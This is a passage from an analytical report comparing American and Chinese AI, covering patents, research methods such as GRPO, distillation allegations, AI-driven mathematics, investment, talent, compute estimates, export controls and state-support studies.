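Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, tried to fix several of these problems. They began with about 7.7 million patents that the US patent office granted between 1976 and 2023, and 5.4 million that the Chinese office granted between 2010 and 2023. To find the AI patents, they trained a language model on examples that American officials had labelled by hand.

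In the researchers' tests, 97% of the patents their model flagged were about AI, and it found 91% of all the AI patents. The figures for the US patent office's own model were 41% and 38%. The researchers then checked their model on Chinese patents, using English abstracts and claims. Compared with other Chinese patents, the ones it flagged cited American AI patents much more and shared more vocabulary with them.

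The US and Chinese patent offices granted almost the same number of AI patents between 2010 and 2023, about 660,000 and 652,000 respectively. In 2023 alone, however, the US office granted 48,197 and the Chinese office 183,302, a ratio of 3.8 to 1 in China's favour. Stanford HAI reports a ratio of about 6 to 1 for 2024 and counts far fewer patents in both countries. Fang's very broad definition covers about a fifth of all patents in each country, and "planning" alone accounts for roughly 14%, so it probably includes a good deal of ordinary business software.

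IBM and Microsoft lead in nearly every category of American AI patents. In China, Tencent and Baidu share the top of the rankings with Huawei, the electricity company State Grid and several universities. The share of Chinese AI patents from outside the ten pioneering cities rose from about 13% to 26%, while the American share from outside the early hubs has stayed close to 50% since 2010.

#### Who learns from whom

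A raw count of citations between the countries would mostly show which one has more patents. Fang and colleagues therefore calculate how readily Chinese patents cite American ones compared with Chinese ones:

*p* = (citations to US patents ÷ number of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

A value of 1 means that Chinese inventors draw on both countries' patents equally, after adjusting for how many patents each country has to cite. The American figure works the same way with the countries swapped.

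Suppose each country has 1,000 older patents. New Chinese patents cite the American ones 100 times and the Chinese ones 200 times, so *p* is 0.5. New American patents cite the Chinese ones 120 times and the American ones 1,200 times, so their *p* is 0.1. China relies on American patents five times as much as the US relies on Chinese ones, even though the new American patents contain slightly more foreign citations.

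The study found the same kind of imbalance, with Chinese AI inventors drawing on American patents far more than American AI inventors draw on Chinese ones. Chinese AI patents are also more likely than other Chinese patents to cite American ones, while American AI patents are less likely than other American patents to cite Chinese ones. The imbalance is largest in algorithms and data-heavy fields and smaller in hardware. Citations in both directions have generally risen since 2005, so the study found little sign that the two countries' AI research is separating.

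Stanford HAI reports the apparent opposite, that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American patents much less. Both findings could be true, as in the example above, because American applicants must disclose the relevant earlier patents they know of and tend to cite a great many. The two teams also used different databases, which may explain some of the difference.

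A more serious problem is that Fang's study counts any patent granted by the US patent office as a "US patent", whoever owns it. Canon, Samsung and Sony are among the largest holders. A Chinese patent that cites "American" technology may therefore be citing a Japanese company's patent, or even a Chinese company's own US patent. The result is stronger evidence that Chinese inventors build on technology patented in the United States than that they build on American inventions. The study also ends in 2023, before DeepSeek published most of its best-known work.

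#### What investors think the patents are worth

Fang and colleagues used share prices to test whether Chinese patents are mostly a way to collect subsidies. If a company's shares rise more than the market around the time it receives a patent, investors probably think the patent will make money. By this measure, AI patents were worth more than other patents in both countries and in all seven fields studied. The Chinese premium was largest in language processing, knowledge processing and vision.

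This is good evidence that many Chinese AI patents have some commercial value. It doesn't rule out that subsidies affected the number of patents, because the method covers only listed companies. Large companies hold many of the AI patents, and the same percentage rise adds more money to a large company's value than to a small one's, so some of the premium may come from the size of the companies that own the patents. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, says the premium includes patents held by universities, but universities have no share price.

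For universities and state-owned firms, the researchers used citations instead. They calculated how often Chinese private firms cite AI patents from each kind of owner, adjusted for the number of patents each kind holds, and scaled the results to add up to 1. The scores were 0.467 for other private firms, 0.321 for state-owned firms and 0.212 for research institutions. The researchers added the last two to get 0.533 and concluded that private firms are more likely to build on the state sector's inventions than on those of other private firms.

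That conclusion doesn't follow. A private firm with no preference would give each of the three groups a third, so the two state groups together would get 0.667. The actual figure is lower. Private firms cite state-owned firms' patents at close to the neutral rate and university patents clearly less. American companies cite institutions' patents about 90% as readily as other companies' patents, while Chinese private firms cite university patents only 45% as readily. This fits the study's own interpretation less well than it fits Ben Murphy's reading of the Five-Year Plan, which is that Chinese companies are poorly connected to the country's researchers. State-sector patents are not simply junk, though, since private firms cite them regularly.

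### Where the main methods came from

Patents are a poor record of the ideas behind chatbots, because researchers announced most of those ideas in papers. Tracing a few important methods shows more directly where the ideas came from, though choosing which methods to include requires judgement.

| Method | First published by | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, 2015 | Add a layer's input to its output, so that very deep networks can learn |
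| Transformer | Google, 2017 | Relates all the tokens in a text to each other through attention |
| Rotary position embedding | Zhuiyi, a company in Shenzhen, 2021 | Records word order by rotating the numbers that represent each token |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Google, 2022 | Gets a model to write out its steps before answering |
| Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) | DeepSeek, 2024 | Trains a model by comparing several of its own answers |
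| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, 2024 | Compresses what a model stores about earlier tokens |

The United States has the stronger claim to the ideas that started new lines of research, above all the transformer. China's recent contributions mostly make existing designs more efficient or effective. The main exception is residual connections, which the transformer uses, but they are hard to assign to either country because researchers in Beijing invented them while working for an American company.

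Reasoning models show how a company can be first with a technology without being the source others build on. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024, but it hid the model's full reasoning and did not publish the training recipe. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper explaining how reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) had taught it to reason. That made DeepSeek the more useful source for a university or small company that wanted to build a reasoning model in 2025.

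DeepSeek's attention method reduces the memory a model needs as it writes. A model keeps a set of numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and in a long conversation these can fill much of a chip's memory. The method stores a compressed version and expands it when needed. The company reported that its V2 model needed 93% less memory for these numbers than its earlier 67-billion-parameter model.

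### DeepSeek's training method, step by step

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024 and later used it to train R1. It works as follows:

1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem, and writes a group of answers.
2. A program gives each answer a score *r*, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each score with the rest of the group, using *A* = (*r* − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.
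4. The training algorithm makes the tokens in answers with a positive *A* more likely in future, and those in answers with a negative *A* less likely.
5. It limits how much one update can change the model, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so *A* is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. A rare success therefore has a large effect. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so developers need questions that the model solves only some of the time.

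The usual alternative to GRPO, which OpenAI published in 2017, needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers, which saves a lot of memory, an advantage for a company short of advanced chips. Researchers in Amsterdam had already used the average of a model's other attempts in a similar way in 2019.

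American developers have adopted GRPO. In 2025, Microsoft used it for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Nvidia for its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models and the Allen Institute for AI for Tülu 3.1. Rotary position embedding is used even more widely, including in Meta's Llama models and the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. To save memory, those OpenAI models use a simpler method from Google instead of DeepSeek's compressed attention.

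All of these examples come from developers who publish their training methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say little about how they train their best models, so outsiders cannot tell how much those models draw on Chinese research. The public record therefore probably understates American borrowing.

### Distillation

Borrowing ideas from published papers is open and normal. In 2026, American companies accused Chinese companies of borrowing less openly, by distilling American models on a very large scale.

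In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives Anthropic's breakdown as more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek.

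In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list and calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies alleged that the companies used proxy services to hide where requests came from, and that DeepSeek trained both R1 and V3 partly on what it extracted. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot too, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

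China's Commerce Ministry answered that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). DeepSeek had given its own account a year earlier, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but accepted that the web pages used to train its base model contained text written by OpenAI's models.

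The ministry has a point about the technique, which Anthropic itself calls legitimate and widely used. Fortune (2026) also noted that the boundary with standard industry practice is unclear. But the complaint is mainly about fake accounts and violations of terms of service, which the ministry's answer doesn't address.

#### Why its contribution is hard to measure

The accusations give little idea of how much distillation helped Chinese firms. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic, which now attributes campaigns to seven laboratories, measured distillation's role in China's AI sector.

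The volume of data is a poor guide to its importance, because the later stages of training use far less of it. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.1% of the tens of trillions of tokens used to train a leading model. But DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples in one later stage of training R1, so even 150,000 good exchanges could matter.

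In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and other American institutions took an open-weight model from Alibaba and trained it on just 1,000 questions with reasoning copied from Google's Gemini. The result, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. So few questions were enough because Alibaba had already trained its model on a great deal of mathematics, and the model mostly needed to learn how to apply it. It is therefore hard to say how much of s1's ability came from Google, from Alibaba and from the researchers.

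The accused companies don't publish their full training data, and the accusers see only the accounts they catch. Some of the exchanges may have been ordinary programming work that nobody used for training. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the copied outputs, but only the accused companies could do that, and they have no reason to publish the result. Anthropic and OpenAI also have an interest in making the accusations, since they would benefit from restrictions on their cheaper rivals.

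Distillation can't copy a model's internal design. Claude's answers don't reveal how its attention works, so DeepSeek and Moonshot must have got their attention methods from their own research and from published papers. Distillation therefore better explains how Chinese models came close on reasoning and coding tests than how their developers run them so cheaply. It also makes those scores weaker evidence of independent invention. The agencies could be right that distillation is central to Chinese companies' strategy, but the published figures don't establish it.

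### Research by the models themselves

In 2026, AI systems began to produce important research results of their own. Mathematics is the easiest field to compare, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

The most famous results are American. In September, OpenAI ran 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours and solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. In October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 families of open problems. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *数学大爆炸！OpenAI 一夜攻克722个数学难题，准黎曼猜想已被证明* that most of the proofs took an unreleased model an average of three hours.

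On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers a day later, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

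DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory, published a more systematic test. Its AlphaProof Nexus system solved nine of the 353 problems it tried from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős (3%), and 44 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences (9%). These success rates are useful because DeepMind also reported its failures. 张 (2026) adds in *挑战厄多斯难题，批量解决44个开放数学猜想，“深度思维”用AI探索科研级别数学问题* that a basic version, built mainly from a commercial language model and Lean, solved the same nine Erdős problems but needed more computing power for the harder ones.

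China's best result came in October, when Xu Disheng of Great Bay University and his colleagues proved the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture using Intern-S2, a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The conjecture, which concerns chaotic systems, had been open for about 30 years. Yicai Global's *Chinese Scientists Use Shanghai AI Lab's Scientific Model* (2026) calls it the first world-class mathematical problem solved by a Chinese model. Starting in August, the model produced thousands of pages, while Xu's team repeatedly corrected its direction. A second group of Chinese mathematicians checked the proof.

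This is a substantial result, but the American lead in this field is large by any reasonable count. That lead is some of the strongest evidence that American laboratories have the most capable models, since nobody can train a model on the answer to an unsolved problem. It is weaker evidence of who invents new AI methods. Not all mathematicians welcome the contest, and Yicai Global reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to companies treating famous problems as benchmark tests.

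Access to computing power also affects the comparison. OpenAI's work on Navier-Stokes took 880,000 agent-hours, which few Chinese laboratories could spare for a single problem, however good their models were.

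## Money, researchers and chips

Analysts use countries' computing power, money and researchers to predict who will build the next leading model, because these inputs come before results. Such predictions work best when an input sets a hard limit. For example, a company with a tenth of the chips it needs can't train a given model in any reasonable time. Inputs are less reliable for predicting the use of AI, because a hospital can run a model that someone else paid to develop. They also don't account for waste, as American overestimates of the Soviet Union showed.

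### Investment

Investors put $285.9 billion into private American AI companies in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones. The American figure comes from the *AI Index*, which gives it as $285.88 billion. Some reports swap two digits and give $258.9 billion.

According to Stanford HAI, American investment rose by 160% in a year and Chinese investment by 32%. The ratio of American to Chinese investment in 2024 was about 12 to 1. A few very large deals account for much of the American increase. OpenAI's $40 billion round was more than three times the Chinese total, and Anthropic's $13 billion round in September also exceeded it.

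The database covers private financing, so it misses much of the money behind Chinese AI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba and Tencent can pay for their models from their other businesses. The database also misses what Google spends on Gemini.

Capital spending covers more of the investment in AI, since it pays for data centres and chips. The five largest American cloud companies spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025. Stanford HAI attributes more than $150 billion of capital spending that year to Google, but the company's own accounts show about $91 billion. For China, Bank of America forecast up to $98 billion of AI capital spending in 2025, more than half of it from the government. The ratio of American to Chinese spending is therefore about 4 to 1, though the American figure includes non-AI spending such as Amazon's warehouses.

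China's guidance funds invested an estimated $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including about $184 billion in AI companies. The fairest American comparison is private investment over many years plus the $20.4 billion in public AI contracts and grants that Stanford HAI counts.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 111 to 1 |
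| All private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 12 to 1 |
| Private AI investment, 2013–25 | $757 billion | $132 billion | 5.7 to 1 |
| The same, plus public money | $778 billion | $316 billion | 2.5 to 1 |
| Capital spending, 2025 | About $400 billion | Up to $98 billion | About 4 to 1 |

The 2.5 to 1 ratio is rough because the periods don't match, and the total counts some money twice if a guidance fund joined a private round. The ratio also doesn't measure how well the state invested.

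Capital spending is probably the best guide to the next frontier models, because it pays for the computers that train them. Revenue matters too, since it pays for later chip purchases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Chinese companies also have less stock-market value to draw on. In January 2026, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla, according to CSIS.

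### Researchers

China educates more of the leading AI researchers, but the United States employs more of them. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who published papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022. Of these, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. But 42% worked in the United States, down from 59% in 2019, and 28% worked in China, up from 11%.

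In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's main papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, often for only a year. This is good evidence that a Chinese company can get near the frontier with people trained in China, but weaker evidence about Chinese companies in general, because DeepSeek deliberately hires young graduates from Chinese universities.

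The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. Most of those already there seem to be staying. The Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. If both findings are right, the loss will affect American laboratories gradually, as they find fewer people to replace those who retire or leave.

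Recent visa changes could speed up this decline, although it began in 2017, long before they took effect. In September 2025, Donald Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for 12 months, on new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled workers hired from abroad. OpenAI can easily pay that for a star researcher, but a university or a start-up often can't. The following month, China introduced the K visa for young scientists and engineers, who don't need a job offer to apply.

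### Two opposite estimates of compute

A Chinese research institute estimated that China had 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" and the United States 31%. Epoch AI, using customs records and data on domestic production, found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimates differ because the two organizations define AI chips, measure their speed and assign them to countries differently.

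A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 67 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers, 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The same chip can look about 30 times as fast at 8-bit precision as at 32-bit. Chinese planners don't always use the same precision. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives a national target for 2025 of 300 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second) in 32-bit arithmetic. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had 788 exaflops in June 2025, but in 16-bit arithmetic. Because the precisions differ, these figures don't show that China had more than doubled its target.

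At 16-bit precision, 788 exaflops equals about 800,000 H100s. If that were 39% of the world total, the world would have had the equivalent of about two million H100s. But Google alone owned the equivalent of around five million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese estimate must therefore either predate most of the American building boom or include a lot of equipment other than leading AI chips.

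Much of the remaining variation between estimates comes from how they treat ownership and location. A Chinese company can own chips in Shanghai, rent them in Malaysia or buy them from a smuggler, and each estimate counts a different combination of these.

| Estimate | China's share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese institute | 39% | "Intelligent computing", broadly defined |
| Epoch AI, in Tao | About 15% | AI compute in China, 2025 |
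| ChinaTalk | About 14% | Chips in China, including smuggled ones, plus chips rented abroad |
| Epoch AI's customs data | About 10% | Chips that ended up in China since 2022 |
| Epoch AI's ownership data | Just over 5% | Chips Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled ones |

The most detailed estimate is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up the chips from every source, in H100-equivalents:

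- about 904,000 from Chinese makers
- about 460,000 from legal foreign purchases
- about 452,000 from smuggling
- about 1,026,000 rented abroad

The total is 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article started from what Chinese models need for training and service and reached nearly the same figure. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the estimate is within an order of magnitude. The Federal Reserve (2026) similarly treats counts of verified Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds.

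Estimates of China's total computing power differ less than estimates of its share of the world total. One ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech on the National Data Administration's website that puts the total at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is also in 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much computing power the rest of the world has.

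The United States has about seven times China's compute, according to Epoch AI's customs data. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and at that rate it takes about 20 months to grow sevenfold. Chinese models have trailed American ones by far less than that, partly because frontier laboratories don't use most of the world's AI compute, as Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains. Chips that rank advertisements or answer routine questions add to the American total without improving the best model. Efficient methods and distillation also help Chinese companies get more from fewer chips.

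### What the United States restricts

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips, of the machines that make such chips, and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to them. The chip rules have changed repeatedly:

- October 2022: The first broad rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but almost the same arithmetic speed.
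- October 2023: A stricter rule stopped those sales. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth, which made it good at running finished models.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing for chips and the most advanced models to much of the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the plan, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the new requirements.
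- April 2025: H20 sales to China stopped.
- November 2025: The Commerce Department suspended for a year a rule, then six weeks old, that extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted ones. The notice is in Federal Register (2025).
- January 2026: The department began to consider sales of the H200 case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse.
- May 2026: The department confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.
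- November 2026: A new rule tightened control of overseas data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies.

The January 2026 rule is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It avoids the precision problem by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits used in each operation. For the H200, 1,979 × 8 and 989 × 16 both give about 15,800, which is below the limit of 21,000. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so Nvidia still can't sell it to China under this policy.

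Exporters must also show that the sale won't delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Sales of a product to China can't exceed half of its sales in the United States.

#### Beijing's own restrictions

Since January, the Chinese government has held back the H200 chip more than Washington has. In July, Beijing prepared to allow limited purchases, which analysts saw as a way to ease a temporary bottleneck in training (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). ByteDance and Tencent then reportedly received 10,000 chips each (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). Reportedly, their American licences allowed up to 100,000 each, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

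By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these chips would add about a third to ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute inside China. Beijing is slowing Chinese laboratories to protect the market for Chinese chips, presumably because it doesn't trust Washington to keep selling.

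#### Smuggling and rental

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

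Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is the largest known suspect in American investigations into the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

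The controls on physical chip exports generally didn't cover remote use, so renting chips abroad didn't require smuggling. The rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users. It also imposes extra licensing on chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as an interim final rule, so officials may still revise it. ABC News reported that the rule took effect immediately, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November.

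By ChinaTalk's figures, losing all rented chips would cut China's compute by 36%. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader replied that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right, since most of the communication in a training run happens inside the data centre. Moonshot expected to need at least twice as long between major releases without overseas computing, which also suggests that rented chips matter for training.

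### Huawei's output

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower than Nvidia's. Its newest, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's output is therefore equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to about 23 million, so Huawei's total computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

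Memory is currently the tightest limit on China's supply of AI chips. An AI chip has a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and usually several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. If the memory is too slow, the logic die sits idle. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Half use slower memory, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

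Chinese memory makers are expanding fast, but if Huawei relies only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. By then, manufacturing will be more of a problem. The United States and its allies keep the best chip-printing machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei can use more silicon to make up for this, but larger chips are more likely to contain a defect.

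Epoch calculates that even if China's HBM production grew 18-fold from the end of 2026, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is at most 18% of what Nvidia might make in 2028.

Huawei's chips look better on some other measures. If an Ascend 950 costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it gives the same memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300, but less than a third of the arithmetic. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic for running a finished model. Huawei also plans to link as many as 8,192 chips into one system, whereas Nvidia's current racks hold 72. Distant chips in such a large system can't all communicate at full speed, so the benefit depends on the software and the task.

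The sizes of actual data centres show a similar pattern. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Do the controls slow China or spur it?

The best evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers is their preference for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it, and smugglers wouldn't find so many buyers if domestic chips were nearly as good. Beijing's decision to let in some H200s is further evidence that domestic chips are worse.

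The controls also appear to have sped up China's own chip industry. During 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. The strongest example of training would be LongCat 2.0, which Meituan says it trained on Chinese chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* questions whether that is technically plausible.

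A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. That claim is hard to reconcile with a 4% share of Nvidia's output, and Huawei benefits if Chinese customers believe it.

Efficient Chinese models are weaker evidence that chip shortages spur innovation than people often assume. A company short of chips has a strong reason to save memory, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have done so. But American companies also want to cut costs, and they can copy any method a Chinese company publishes. If both sides adopt a method that doubles what a chip can do, the gap between them stays the same.

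In the longer term, export controls could help Huawei improve its software. Nvidia's tools are better than Huawei's partly because the best laboratories have spent years finding their faults. If the controls push those laboratories to Huawei, its tools will improve faster. Epoch AI considers this plausible but at an early stage. Its *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* forecasts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

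The export controls probably both deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power now and help Huawei win customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Whether that trade-off suits Washington depends on how much the next few years matter. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Those sales would also have taken customers from Huawei, which is probably why Beijing has let in so few of the chips.

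### Electricity and local opposition

China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, more than twice as much as the United States, according to CSIS. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, so ten of them would use less than 1% of China's output and about 2% of America's. There may still be local shortages that national totals don't show.

China also needs more electricity for the same amount of computing, because its chips are less efficient. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data and finds that China has about 11% of the world's AI compute measured by electrical power, roughly twice its share by computing speed. China has abundant electricity to run weaker chips in larger numbers, but it can't do much of this until it can make more chips.

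American companies have the chips but often struggle to get a grid connection or permission to build. Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks these disputes, counted $98 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. This figure overstates the loss because it includes the full planned cost of projects that may go ahead later or move to another county. Even so, a year's delay is expensive because the industry's total capacity more than triples in that time.

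## Studies of whether Chinese state support works

Much of the money behind Chinese AI comes from the state, but spending totals don't show whether it achieved anything. Comparing China before and after the 2017 plan doesn't isolate the plan's effect either, because companies and investors around the world were already taking up deep learning by then. Deep learning, the use of large neural networks, had begun to transform image recognition in 2012. Chinese firms would have made a good deal of progress without the plan.

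Whether the plan appears to have worked also depends on the measure, and neither patents nor investment shows whether it did. AI's share of Chinese patents rose from 3% in 2014 to about 20% in 2023, according to SCCEI, which suggests success. China attracted 48% of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but by 2025 private investors were putting 23 times as much into American AI companies as into Chinese ones, which suggests failure. But the State Council published the plan in July 2017, too late to explain most of that year's investment boom, and the later gap is due in large part to a few very large American deals.

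A fair test of state support would compare firms or places that received more of it with otherwise similar ones that received less. The closest attempts are by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, with various co-authors. Their studies are careful, but they share data sources and methods, so an error in one could easily affect the others.

### Police data and facial recognition

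A firm that wins a contract with a Chinese police department may get data as well as money. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether access to such data also helps firms develop products for customers outside government.

The economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the firms' names. They then compared firms whose first contract was a "data-rich" police contract with firms whose first was a "data-scarce" one. A contract was data-rich if the local prefecture had bought more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had bought fewer. Comparing firms that won contracts with firms that didn't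 would have been misleading, because stronger firms win more contracts.

To measure innovation, they counted the software products that firms registered with the industry ministry. The table gives the increase three years after the first contract, adjusted for each firm's starting level and for growth across the industry.

| Software | After a data-scarce contract | After a data-rich contract | Difference |
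|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 products | 7.7 products | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 products | 8.5 products | 2.9 |

The last column shows the estimated effect of the extra data, an increase of 20% for commercial software and 52% for government software over output before the contract. The commercial estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 0.8 to 2.9 products. The estimated effect is also only a quarter of the total rise in commercial software after a data-rich contract. The rest could come from the contract money, a better reputation or growth that would have happened anyway.

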